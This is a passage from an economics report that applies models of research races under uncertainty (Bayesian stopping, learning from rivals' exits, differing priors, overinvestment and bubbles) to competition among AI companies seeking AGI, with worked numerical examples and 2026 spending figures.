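A more crowded race also means that more firms are failing at once, so confidence falls faster, and eventually this outweighs the extra urgency. The table applies Hussain's formula to an invented case with a 50% prior and no discounting. Effort is scaled so that 100 equals a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, the level each of two firms would choose if it were certain that the prize existed.

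| Years without success | Effort of each firm, if there are two | Effort of each firm, if there are five | Confidence with two firms | Confidence with five firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 67 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 45 | 48 | 45% | 36% |
| 2 | 41 | 36 | 41% | 27% |
| 5 | 31 | 19 | 31% | 15% |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 21% | 8% |

Each firm in the five-firm race starts out working harder than either firm in the two-firm race, but is working less hard by the second year. After ten years, the five firms still do slightly more research in total than the two. So the reversal does not depend on the quirk with discounting, though the steady long-run effort does.

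This complicates Loury's disagreement with Lee and Wilde over whether competition makes each firm do more research, because the answer can change during a single race when the prize may not exist. Hussain warns that statistical studies could show competition either raising or lowering research, depending on the stage of the race they measure.

Doubt about whether the prize exists also limits the number of firms that enter. Before the race starts, each of n firms in Hussain's model expects a profit of qW / (2n − 1). If entering costs F, firms keep joining as long as each can still expect a profit of at least F. With a prize of $1,000 million and an entry cost of $50 million, ten firms would enter if the prize were certain to exist, and five would enter if it had a 50% chance of existing. Two firms will enter only if q is at least 3F/W, which is 15% here.

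In the model without an entry cost, an unlimited number of firms join the race. If none succeeds immediately, so many simultaneous failures convince them all that there is nothing to find. Hussain calls the result a flash of innovative activity.

That extreme case shows that all of these results depend on the assumption that each firm's luck is independent. If fifty laboratories try the same method and it doesn't work, they learn roughly what one laboratory would have. When AI companies train similar models on similar data, adding up their firm-years overstates the evidence against AGI.

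### When a rival gets partway

A rival's success can be encouraging too. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower could drop out as soon as the leader was slightly ahead. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, pointed out that this changes if nobody is sure how hard the task is. When the leader completes an intermediate step, the follower is further behind and so less likely to win, but it also learns that the step can be done. As Choi puts it, "If you can do that, why not me?" The follower speeds up if this encouragement outweighs the effect of being further behind.

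*Strategic Information Revelation and Revenue Sharing in an R&D Race* (Jansen, 1999) calls these the strategic effect and the informational effect. It notes that Choi's example was superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry electricity without resistance. In 1986 J. Georg Bednorz and K. Alex Müller announced a ceramic that did this at 35 kelvin, a higher temperature than had seemed possible. Other physicists took it as a sign that better materials might exist. By 1987 a team had reached about 90 kelvin, and hundreds of scientists joined the search.

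The size of the prize determines which effect is stronger. Dosis and Muthoo model two firms that must each complete a research stage and then a development stage, using a technology that works for both stages or for neither. The first firm to complete the research stage therefore proves that the technology works for both.

Suppose that in each period, full effort costs a firm $10 million and gives it a 20% chance of completing a feasible stage. By Dosis and Muthoo's formulas, the firm left behind should give up if the final prize is worth less than about $181 million and otherwise work at full effort. With a prize as large as people imagine for superintelligence, a leader's partial success would not make any rival give up.

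In the same model, a small increase in the prize can make firms give up sooner, even though each is free to come back if the other succeeds. When the prize is just below $181 million, a firm that completes the research stage faces no competition for the rest of the race. Just above that amount, the other firm competes hard to catch up, so finishing the research stage first is worth less. As a result, while both firms are still in the research stage, they stop trying when confidence falls to 50%, rather than 38% with the slightly smaller prize.

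Drug companies provide evidence that firms learn from one another in this way. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) followed drugs in phase II trials, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works, between 1997 and 2014. On average, a rival's failure had a negligible effect on a company's own projects. But when the failed drug used the same technology, companies dropped their own projects at a 23% higher rate, and when it was also aimed at the same disease, the rate more than doubled. The doubling suggests that companies cared more about what the failure implied for their own chances than about the benefit of losing a competitor.

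*Rival Signals and Project Selection* also finds that, among the 15 largest drug companies from 1999 to 2016, a firm was more likely to move its own drug into human trials if rivals had late-stage projects in the same market, and less likely if the rivals' projects were at an early stage. An early project mostly indicates future competition, while a late one also indicates that the problem can be solved. These associations could partly reflect markets that became attractive to all firms at once.

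Something similar may have happened in AI, when rivals such as Anthropic saw from OpenAI's reasoning models that the method worked. Choi's effect, however, is only as strong as the link between the step and the goal. Dosis and Muthoo assume that completing the first stage proves the second is possible, but solving famous mathematics problems does not prove that an AI system can do every part of an ordinary job, let alone that doing so would give its owner a decisive lead.

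### Results that arrive late

In the models so far, firms learn at once whether their work succeeded. Klein and colleagues add a delay, which they illustrate with the search for planets around other stars. When Didier Queloz began his doctorate in 1992, years of searching had found nothing, but those failures had driven away much of the competition. In 1995 he and his supervisor, Michel Mayor, announced the discovery that later won them a Nobel Prize.

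In this model, investors take turns deciding, once each, whether to invest, like successive classes of students choosing a research topic. Each investor must consider whether success is possible and whether earlier investors have already succeeded without knowing it. The attraction of investing is the posterior probability that success is possible, multiplied by the chance that, if it is, none of the work still in progress will succeed first.

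This example uses the earlier numbers (λ = 0.2, c = $10 million, W = $1,000 million and a 50% prior), with ten firm-years of effort available each year and a two-year delay before any result. It ignores discounting to keep the sums short. Everyone invests at the full rate for about 1.15 years. No results have arrived by then, so confidence that the prize exists is still 50%. But 11.5 firm-years of work are under way, and if the prize exists, there is only a 10% chance that all of it will fail. The chance that the prize exists and all this work fails is therefore 50% × 10% = 5%, which is the threshold, so investment stops.

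Effort resumes after two years, when the first results begin to arrive. If those results are failures, confidence falls, but so does the amount of unfinished work. The second wave starts at half the original rate and shrinks to about a tenth of it before effort pauses again. Over all the waves, total effort approaches the same 14.7 firm-years as before.

Investors may pause their spending even when they still think the prize could exist. In this example, they stop while they see an even chance that it exists, because they think they are too late to win it. Some of those who invest after the pause are more pessimistic about whether it exists.

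The sharp pauses depend on constant costs. When Klein and colleagues assume that hurrying is expensive, investment never stops completely, though it can still rise and fall if the delay is neither too short nor too long. If investors can choose when to act and the delay is long enough, they invest in bursts separated by the length of the delay. With a shorter delay, there is a single burst.

AI development has delays of both kinds, since training a large model takes months and building a data centre can take years. A company planning a data centre has to consider what its rivals will have achieved by the time the centre opens. But AI companies make these decisions repeatedly, unlike the investors in the research-race model, and they can use a data centre for other work if they lose the race.

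### What counts as failure in AI

The models need a clear line between success and failure. In the AI race, a company can fail to build AGI and still release a profitable product, which affects when it should stop and what it should learn.

Suppose that each firm-year of research brings in $6 million from selling the resulting models. The net cost of the search is then $4 million per firm-year, so the threshold in the example falls from 5% to 2%, and searchers with a 50% prior continue for about 19.5 firm-years instead of 14.7. If the research brings in $10 million or more per firm-year, it pays for itself, and a company should continue even if it is certain that no larger prize exists.

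(Only revenue that depends on new research counts. Income that a company would earn anyway from its existing models can help it to pay for a search but doesn't make the search more worthwhile.)

Spending is therefore poor evidence of how likely a company thinks a decisive lead is. A developer that keeps investing may think such a lead is likely, may think it is very unlikely but enormously valuable, or may just expect the next model to sell.

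AI progress also arrives as a stream of partial results, which *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (Balmaceda, 2025) models better. A firm has an idea that may be good or bad, and it watches a noisy signal of the idea's quality while still selling its existing product. Its confidence rises or falls depending on whether the results so far look more like those of a good idea or a bad one. The firm adopts the idea if confidence reaches an upper threshold, abandons it at a lower one, and keeps researching in between. Several firms can profit from similar ideas, so the race isn't winner-take-all.

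In a model of this kind, a year without AGI can raise confidence that AGI is achievable if capabilities improved faster than a sceptic would have expected, as they did in 2026 in mathematics and on Epoch AI's staff tasks. But a benchmark score is useful evidence only if believers and sceptics would have predicted different scores, so steady improvement that both expected should not change their confidence.

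Capability is also only one of the three parts of q. A better model is evidence that somebody can build AGI, but if rivals match it within months, that is some evidence against a decisive lead. The same release can therefore raise one part of q and lower another. Control is harder to learn about this way, because the failure that would settle the question might also end the search.

Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that leads in AI can become decisive. The first thinks that if leads can become decisive, some company will pull at least a year ahead of the rest, with a hazard rate λ of 0.3 a year. After three years in which no company does, the updating formula lowers this person's estimate to 29%. The second thinks leads will start to widen only once AI does most AI research. On this view, λ has been close to zero so far, so three years of short leads leave the estimate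 at about 50%.

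## What happens when rivals disagree about feasibility

The two observers of AI leads in the last example disagree even though they have seen the same three years of evidence. Economists say that people who would still disagree given identical evidence have differing priors. Rivals in a race can also disagree because one has private information, which is evidence the other lacks, such as the result of a secret experiment.

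Rivals may disagree about feasibility because they have different private information or because they hold different priors. The two cases can look alike in practice, since in both one company is confident and another is doubtful. But rivals tend to learn each other's private information by watching each other, so disagreement based on it should shrink, while disagreement based on differing priors can last as long as the race does.

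### Why some disagreements shrink

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must have the same estimate once their estimates are common knowledge. An estimate is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Two people who trust each other reach that state by telling each other their estimates.

Aumann gives the example of a coin that might be biased. Two people start out thinking every possible bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. If one gets heads and the other tails, the first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds and the second puts it at one-third. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise their estimates to one-half.

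Rivals take longer to agree if neither knows how much evidence the other has. Suppose each tosses the coin four times, and one gets three heads while the other gets one. Their estimates are again two-thirds and one-third, but each might suspect that the other's estimate comes from a single toss and give it less weight. They may then still disagree after exchanging estimates once. By Aumann's theorem, they will eventually agree if they keep announcing their revised estimates.

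Competitors have little reason to be open about what they find. A company with good news would rather hide it, and one with bad news may still sound confident in public. Competitors can learn more from what a rival does than from what it says, because hiring researchers or building a data centre costs money. If they can't see a rival's actions either, they have no reason to move closer to agreement. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, models two firms that can't see each other's findings or decisions. A firm in that position can keep working on a hopeless project long after its rival has dropped it.

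Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to people who start with different priors. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that such differences have no rational basis, so two people with the same information should hold the same probabilities. Aumann remarked that his result might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. He didn't think the point was conclusive, because such people might suspect each other of biased reasoning.

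Shared evidence can even push people with different priors further apart for a while. For the two searchers who began at 90% and 50% in the earlier table, five firm-years of failure widen the gap from 40 points to 50. The gap closes only after much more failure, and the optimist's odds stay nine times as high as the other searcher's throughout.

In AI, some disagreement about feasibility comes from private information, because the leading companies have models and test results that outsiders haven't seen. But private information can't easily explain the disagreements that the RAND review found among colleagues who look at the same data.

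### How a better-informed firm can lose

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, describe a race in which the firm with better private information wins less often than its rival. An established firm and a startup pursue a discovery that may be impossible. They have the same prior, the same costs and the same ability. Before the race, each receives good or bad news about feasibility. The news can be misleading, but the established firm's is more reliable. Each firm sees at once if the other quits, and a firm that quits can't come back. (In their notation, q is the reliability of a firm's news and π is the prior.)

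The firms can't change their speed, so they decide only how long to stay in the race. A firm that has nothing more to learn from its rival leaves when its confidence that the prize exists falls to the stopping threshold, c/(λW).

The numbers in the following example are invented, and the outcomes follow from Awaya and Krishna's formulas. The prior is 50%, the established firm's news is right 75% of the time and the startup's is right 60% of the time. Each firm has a hazard rate λ of 0.2 a year. The cost is $10 million a year and the prize is $200 million, which puts the threshold at 25%.

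| Established firm's news | Startup's news | Chance that the prize exists, given both | Outcome if nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 82% | Both stay for 6.5 years |
| Good | Bad | 67% | Both stay for 4.5 years |
| Bad | Good | 33% | The startup stays for 2 years, alone |
| Bad | Bad | 18% | Neither races |

An established firm with bad news puts the chance of a prize at 25%, so it stays out. The startup sees this and infers that the firm's news was bad. It then searches alone if its own news was good and stays out if its own news was bad. When the established firm races, the startup infers that the firm's news was good and races too, whatever its own news was.

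Over all four cases, the startup has a 19.2% chance of making the discovery and the established firm has a 16.7% chance. The firms have equal chances whenever both race, so the difference comes entirely from the searches the startup makes alone.

The established firm could in principle learn from the startup too. If it knew that the startup had good news, it would want to race, because 33% is above the threshold. But a startup that sees the established firm racing is encouraged and stays for at least four and a half years, even if its own news was bad. The established firm would have to pay to keep racing for that long to find out what the startup knew. It also can't make the startup quit by pretending to be confident, since that would make the startup more confident.

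In this model, each firm's expected profit still rises with the reliability of its own information, so Awaya and Krishna warn established firms against dismissing their experienced researchers in the hope of becoming the upstart. The established firm is at a disadvantage because its rival can see what it decides. In a version of the model where neither firm can see the other exit, the better-informed firm has the higher expected profit.

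The startup's advantage also disappears if the established firm's news is perfectly reliable or the startup's own news is worthless, because a startup that sees its rival leave then has no good reason to carry on. Even in the example, the advantage is only two and a half percentage points, which an established firm with more money or computing power could easily make up.

In the model, the startup that carries on after a better-informed firm has given up is drawing the right conclusion from everything it knows, though an outsider might call it overconfident. So when an AI company persists with an approach that a larger rival has abandoned, we can't tell from its persistence alone whether it has different priors or just different evidence.

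### What a rival's exit reveals

The startup above learns from its rival's exit whether the rival's news was good or bad. In *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2007), news can vary by degree. Each of two firms has a private signal of how high the hazard rate is, and firms with better news plan to stay in the race longer.

While two firms are racing, each can tell that the other's news about feasibility was good enough to keep it in the race, and possibly much better. When one quits, the other learns that its rival's news was only just good enough to keep it racing until then. This is worse than the remaining firm had assumed, so its confidence drops suddenly.

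If the two firms had similar news, the remaining firm quits as soon as its rival does and wishes it had quit earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. If the remaining firm's news was much better than the quitter's, it carries on alone. The quitter then regrets quitting when it did, because it would have stayed longer if it had known what its rival knew.

Suppose each firm runs a secret pilot experiment before the race, and a quick success suggests that the full discovery will be quick too. Before the pilots, the firms think the hazard rate could be any positive number, with an average of 0.2 a month. The prize is worth $100 million and racing costs each firm $10 million a month. The table applies Moscarini and Squintani's formulas to these invented numbers, assuming nobody succeeds.

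| Length of A's pilot | Length of B's pilot | A quits after | B quits after | If they shared results, both would quit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 months | 4.25 months | 4.25 months | 1.5 months |
| 12 months | 1 month | 4.25 months | 7.75 months | 6 months |

When both pilots were slow, each firm stays because the other is still there, and they spend almost three times as much as they would have if they had shared their results. When B's pilot was much faster, the firms do twelve firm-months of research between them, the same as if they had shared results. But B does the last part alone, so success comes later on average.

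Moscarini and Squintani conclude that, compared with a single team maximising the two firms' joint profit, secrecy leads to too much research when the firms' private news agrees and to research that is too slow when it disagrees. On average the delay matters more if the project looks promising and the team is impatient enough.

Awaya and Krishna mention a possible real case. Around 2006, Sony and a joint venture between Canon and Toshiba were the main competitors developing a new kind of television screen. Sony publicly abandoned the technology in 2009, and other firms soon did the same. An earlier draft of Awaya and Krishna's paper cites "fifth-generation" computers, which American and British firms gave up on after a Japanese consortium did.

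Firms might also leave together because they all saw the same public bad news. Moscarini and Squintani suggest distinguishing the two explanations by looking at firms with very different costs and rewards. Public bad news should drive such firms out at different times, so if they leave together, they are probably learning from each other's exits.

The survivor's curse could also affect AI companies, though this is an inference that Moscarini and Squintani do not discuss. As long as every leading company stays in the race, each may suppose that the others have encouraging private results about AGI. If none of them has such results, they could still keep one another in the race for some time. But if a company stays only for the sales, its rivals learn little about AGI from whether it stays or leaves.

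### Why the entrants tend to be optimists

Differing priors affect who enters a race. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) showed that people who choose the option they think most likely to succeed are more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them. Suppose three projects each have a 30% chance of success, and an entrepreneur rates them at 20%, 30% and 40%. The estimates are right on average, but the entrepreneur will choose the project rated at 40%.

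The people in Van den Steen's argument are rational and differ only in their priors. The same mechanism leads them to expect to outperform others, to credit their successes to their own choices and to blame their failures on circumstances. In an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?*, Van den Steen (2002) argued that such biases also hinder learning. A founder who blames each failed attempt on bad luck will lose confidence in the prize more slowly than the updating formula requires.

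*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar effect in groups. Several people could each take an action that would affect everyone, and each will act if they judge that it would do more good than harm. Suppose the action is in fact harmful, and the typical error in people's estimates is as large as the harm. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action beneficial. The chance that at least one of them acts is about half with four people and 82% with ten.

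The problem arises in this model even though everyone wants what is best for the group, because whoever has the most favourable estimate decides what happens, however many others disagree. The winner's curse in auctions works the same way, since the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win and overpay.

The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value, so careful bidders bid less than they think it is worth. Bostrom and colleagues recommend similar caution to anyone who could act alone. In one of their examples, four people can each take an action that is as likely to be good as bad, and each should act only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. They also suggest taking a vote or deferring to existing institutions.

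Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to the prevailing view might not have improved history, because many people who defied it are now admired for doing so. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, treats this concession as the main lesson. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

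The people who found companies to build superintelligence, and the investors who back them, are probably among those with the highest estimates of q. This is an inference from the arguments of Van den Steen and of Bostrom and colleagues, who did not study AI companies. If well-informed people's estimates of q were spread evenly between 0% and 60%, and only those with estimates above 45% founded companies, the founders' average estimate would be 52.5%, compared with 30% for the whole group. The same selection should apply to each part of q, so founders may also be too confident that they could control what they build.

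The confidence of AI founders is weak evidence that the prize exists, because they would be confident either way. They aren't necessarily wrong, since they may have better evidence than outsiders, which would justify some of their optimism. Some founders may not be optimists at all, because a huge possible prize or good sales can justify the spending.

### A race between two doubters

Suppose two players must each decide, at the same time, whether to race for a prize that may not exist. Racing lowers a player's payoff by 10 whether or not the prize exists. If it does exist, winning it adds 100 and a win by the rival subtracts 60. A player who races alone is then certain to win, and two racers have equal chances. This game is an illustration and doesn't come from a published paper.

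If both players race and the prize exists, each has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 60, for an average gain of 20. Each player's expected payoff is therefore 20q − 10. A player who races alone expects 100q − 10, and the one who stays out expects −60q. With q at 30%, the payoffs are as follows, with player A's first.

| | B races | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | −4, −4 | 20, −18 |
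| **A stays out** | −18, 20 | 0, 0 |

A does better by racing whether B races (−4 rather than −18) or stays out (20 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and each expects to lose 4, although both would have done better if neither had raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as it was for the two firms that rushed, but here each player thinks there is probably nothing to win.

If the rival races, racing is better when 20q − 10 is greater than −60q, or when q is above 12.5%. If the rival stays out, racing is better when q is above 10%. So once q exceeds 12.5%, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. But the players are better off both racing than both staying out only when 20q − 10 is greater than zero, or when q is above 50%. When q is between 12.5% and 50%, two players who agree about the odds will both race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

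Player A is a believer who puts q at 90%, and player B is a sceptic who puts it at 5%. Each knows the other's view and thinks it mistaken. B values racing against A at −9 and staying out at −3, so B stays out. A races alone and expects to gain 80. If B had also been a believer, both would have raced and each would have expected to gain only 8.

The disagreement has halved spending on the race and given A a strong reason not to change B's mind. Bonomi (2025), in *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion*, finds the opposite incentive among colleagues who share the results of their work. An optimist works harder early on, hoping that a success will convince the sceptics to do more. An AI company has both incentives, since it may want an early breakthrough to impress its investors and staff but not its competitors.

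B stays out only because B attributes A's decision to a different prior, and so learns nothing from it. If B suspected instead that A had the same prior but different evidence, B would have to treat A's decision to race as evidence that the prize exists. Suppose B thinks a player in A's position is three times as likely to race if the prize exists as if it doesn't. Seeing A race then raises B's estimate from 5% to about 14%, which is enough to make B race as well. Any ratio above about 2.7 would be enough.

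If the prize doesn't exist in this game, the only loss is the wasted 10. The game therefore doesn't fit a sceptic who expects the winner to lose control and would want to stop the believer.

### When a sceptic races anyway

B's decision to stay out depends on the loss of 60. If L is the loss from a rival's win, it is worth racing against a rival who also races when q exceeds 20/(100 + L). The table shows what happens as L changes.

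| Loss if the rival wins (L) | Racing against a racing rival is worthwhile if q exceeds | Both racing is better than neither if q exceeds | Does the 5% sceptic race against the believer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | No |
| 60 | 12.5% | 50% | No |
| 100 | 10% | Never | No |
| 400 | 4% | Never | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | Never | Yes |

The sceptic joins the race once the loss exceeds 300, or three times the value of winning. Someone who put q at only 1% would join once the loss exceeded 1,900. They would hardly expect to find a prize, but would race as insurance against a rival finding it unopposed.

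The loss, L, also determines whether a rival's entry makes a player more or less inclined to race. If L is less than 100, the value of winning, the player is less inclined to race, because the rival halves the chance of winning. If L is more than 100, the player is more inclined to race, because racing is now a way to avoid the loss. The two effects balance when L is 100.

With a loss of 400, the sceptic would stay out if the believer did. But if the believer races, the sceptic expects −17.5 from racing and −20 from staying out, and so races too. The believer then expects −145, because being 90% sure of the prize also means expecting a 45% chance of suffering the loss. The believer would much prefer that neither raced, but if the two decide at the same time, racing is still the believer's best choice.

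The outcome would be different if the believer had to move first and in plain view. Knowing that the sceptic would follow, the believer would compare −145 with 0 and stay out. So a sceptic who is certain to respond can prevent a race, as long as the believer knows this and can't get far ahead before the sceptic notices, as secret research would allow.

An example from Bostrom and colleagues shows how fear of a rival can overcome reluctance. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat had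 few doubts that a bomb was possible, but overestimating a rival could draw someone who does doubt feasibility into a race in the same way.

Having more racers weakens the pressure on a sceptic. If n players would be racing in total, including the sceptic, joining is worthwhile only when q is greater than 10n/(100 + L). With a loss of 400, someone at 5% would join one racing rival but not two, because a third racer has only a one-in-three chance of preventing a rival's win. (This assumes that the sceptic would mind equally whichever rival won.)

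Disagreement should therefore calm a race among companies more than a race among states. A company that loses to a competitor might lose its market, but its shareholders can invest elsewhere, so its loss may well be smaller than the prize. A government that expects a hostile power to use superintelligence against it may consider the loss many times larger than the gain from winning. It might then race even if its own experts think superintelligence very unlikely, because its rival's experts disagree.

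## When a race leads to too much investment

A government that joins a race out of fear may be choosing sensibly for itself while the world spends too much. Economists call this overinvestment, meaning more effort than a planner who counted everyone's gains and losses would choose. A planner who thinks the prize probably exists would approve spending that a more doubtful planner would stop, so anyone who says that AI companies are overinvesting should also say how likely they think the prize is to exist.

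### Why failure doesn't prove waste

In the earlier example of a search for a $1,000 million prize, a planner who starts out 50% confident that the prize exists would stop after about 14.7 firm-years of failure, when that confidence has fallen to 5%. This search finds nothing 53% of the time, but it gains $376 million on average after costs.

So whether AGI arrives won't by itself show whether companies spent too much looking for it. A firm that found the prize after 17 firm-years would have been lucky, because by then the odds no longer justified the cost.

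### When rivals stop at the right time

A race doesn't always lead to too much investment. Suppose that every unit of effort costs the same, all firms see each other's failures at once, the winner gains exactly what society gains, and the firms share the planner's belief. The firms then stop where the planner would, because rivals don't change the stopping threshold, so rivalry affects who wins but not how much searching gets done.

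*Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) reaches a similar result for a different choice, in which two firms with fixed research budgets decide which method to use. The established method is slow but sure to work eventually. The new method is faster if it works, and it works either for both firms or for neither. The first firm to succeed gets a share α of the reward and the other gets the rest, so α is 50% if being first brings no advantage and 100% if the winner takes all.

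Equally able firms behave exactly as they would if they were maximising their joint profit, whatever α is. Suppose the established method has a hazard rate of 0.1 a year and the new one has a rate of 0.2 if it works. Both firms drop the new method when their confidence that it works falls to 50%, because its expected hazard rate is then also 0.1.

The result changes if one firm is better at using the new method. A joint plan would have the weaker firm drop the method early, because each of its failures lowers confidence in the method and makes the stronger firm give up sooner. In a race, the weaker firm keeps using the new method longer than under the joint plan whenever there is any advantage in being first. If that advantage is large, the weaker firm continues even after the established method would be quicker for it, because its failures help discourage its stronger rival.

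By Das and Klein's formula, the discovery comes soonest if the winner gets 60% of the reward, given the rates above and a discount rate of 5%. It comes later if the winner has no advantage, because the weaker firm then leaves too much of the work to the stronger one.

AI companies differ a good deal in computing power and staff, so the case of equal firms doesn't describe them well. The model suggests that weaker developers will stay too long with the leader's approach instead of trying something else. But we can't use it to judge whether the industry's total budget is too large, because firms in the model don't choose their budgets.

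### When the winner gains at others' expense

The winner's gain may be larger than society's. A new product can take customers from older ones, and a state with a decisive lead might gain mostly by weakening its rivals. Suppose the discovery is worth $1,000 million to society, but the winner gains $2,000 million because other people lose $1,000 million. Firms now stop at 2.5% confidence instead of 5%. They search for about 18.3 firm-years, which is 3.6 too many.

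The table shows the results for other values of the winner's gain. The last column gives the average loss to society from stopping at the wrong time, calculated at the start of the search using the 50% prior. These figures are simple calculations from the stopping rule and don't come from a published paper.

| Winner's gain ($ million) | Firms stop at | Longest search (firm-years) | Compared with the planner | Average loss ($ million) |
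|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 11.0 | 3.7 too short | 9 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 14.7 | The same | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 18.3 | 3.6 too long | 5 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 23.0 | 8.3 too long | 21 |

If the race runs to the end, the extra 3.6 firm-years cost $36 million. The average loss is only about $5 million, because somebody finds the prize before then almost half the time, and the extra searching still has a small chance of success.

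With W for the winner's gain and V for the value to society, the search runs too long by

(1/λ) × ln[(λW − c) / (λV − c)].

The prior doesn't appear in this formula. As long as the firms and the planner start with the same estimate of feasibility, and it is high enough for them to begin, the result is the same whether that estimate is 50% or 90%.

For states, the gap between W and V could be very large. In the game between two doubters, winning added 100 and a rival's win subtracted 60, so the two players together gained only 40 from a discovery. If the loser's loss had been 100 or more, a planner acting for both players would not have searched, and everything the players spent would have been overinvestment.

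### When hurrying costs more

Constant costs are a generous assumption, because a company in a hurry pays more for chips, electricity and staff. Suppose two firms can each double their speed, but a unit of hurried effort costs $15 million instead of $10 million. As in this report's first example, each may rush for fear of losing the whole prize.

If both rush all the way, they have the same 47% chance of finding the prize as before, but they spend $146 million on average instead of $97 million. In return, a successful search ends about a year sooner. That is worth the money to society only if a year's delay would cost about 10% of the discovery's value. For a cure for a common disease it might well. (The firms would probably slow down as they lost confidence, which would make the extra cost somewhat smaller.)

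### When the searchers are optimists

Founders and their investors are probably more optimistic than other well-informed people, for the reasons given in the previous section. Suppose the firms start with a prior of 90% and the planner with 50%. The firms then search for up to 25.7 firm-years, 11 more than the planner would. This excess is three times the one caused by doubling the winner's gain. Under the planner's prior, the extra search loses $33 million on average, while under the firms' prior it gains $29 million.

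One cautious way to deal with such disputes is a rule proposed by Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong, which Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022) use in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*. Under this rule, one outcome is better than another only if it is better according to everyone's beliefs and every mixture of them. If people's priors range from 50% to 90%, any search that ends before 14.7 firm-years is too short and any that lasts beyond 25.7 is too long, but the rule can't determine whether a search that ends between those points is too short or too long.

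In AI the range of beliefs is much wider. Someone who puts q at 2% wouldn't start the search in the example, so if that person's view counts, we can't use the rule to show even that some searching is better than none. We can still use it to show that some races go on too long. For example, firms with a 90% prior and a private gain of $2,000 million would search for up to 29.3 firm-years, which is too long by anybody's beliefs.

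Optimism can also differ from firm to firm. Das and Klein describe a 2018 model by Wong in which each firm has its own technology and some technologies are more likely to work than others. If the winner takes the whole prize, the firms together search too much. Giving the loser a share helps, but no way of dividing the prize gets both firms to stop at the right time. Either the firm with the worse prospects quits too late or the one with the better prospects quits too soon.

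### When firms stop too soon

All these forces lengthen the search. The second externality from the start of this report, that discoveries benefit people who didn't pay for them, has the opposite effect. If the winner in the example collects only $500 million of the $1,000 million that society gains, firms give up at 10% confidence, 3.7 firm-years too early.

Stopping too early in this case costs society $9 million on average, almost twice as much as running 3.6 firm-years too long. A firm that quits too early gives up while the odds are still good, whereas the expected value of searching a little too long is only slightly below its cost. So someone who didn't know whether the winner's gain was half or double the value to society should prefer slightly too much searching to too little. This no longer holds when the winner's gain is several times the value to society.

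Haddad and colleagues estimate that when firms working on similar technology do 10% more research, a company's own sales are 1.5% to 2% higher. When firms selling competing products do 10% more, its sales are only about 0.2% lower, by two of their three measures. These are averages over several decades for American companies, most of which were not racing for a single large prize.

Investors can therefore lose money on research that was worth doing. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said in November 2025 that investors in the biotechnology boom of the 1990s lost money as a group, but that the world got some life-saving drugs (Kiplinger, *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*).

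### Speculative bubbles

The rest of Haddad and colleagues' work concerns periods when investors overpay for innovation. They looked at more than a million American patents and defined a bubble as a time when an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years, beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points, and risen by more than half over five years. They found 74 such cases between 1962 and 2017, counting each industry in each year separately. Some of these were surely real booms rather than bubbles, as they acknowledge.

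During a bubble, a company's innovations raised its share price about 40% more than usual, but its profits, sales and productivity over the next five years were no better than usual. Inventors also responded to the high prices, producing about 15% more patents in a typical field.

A company's share price normally fell when its competitors innovated, but in a bubble it hardly moved, even though the company's sales suffered just as much. Too much optimism about the whole industry would not explain this, because investors would still have marked down the companies that fell behind.

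Haddad and colleagues conclude that investors disagree about which firm will win. Each firm's shares end up with the people who believe in it most and aren't worried by a rival's success. Suppose everyone agrees that a prize is worth $1,000 million and that one of two firms will get it. If each firm's backers give it an 80% chance, they will value the firms at $800 million each, or $1,600 million together. The market would then finance far too much searching, although nobody has overestimated q. Big investors own fewer of an industry's companies in a bubble than at other times, which supports this explanation.

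In the model, a planner would tax the creation of new firms during a bubble. The planner would base the tax on competitors' lost profits, because share prices don't reflect the damage.

### What AI companies are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, most of which now goes on data centres and the equipment inside them. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

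Capital spending is using up most of the cash the four companies generate, leaving them with $62 billion a year, down from $209 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has also promised to make $924 billion of purchases.

The two leading independent developers are in very different positions. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Under standard accounting it lost $80 billion, but most of that came from a change in the estimated value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Excluding this and other non-cash items, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion.

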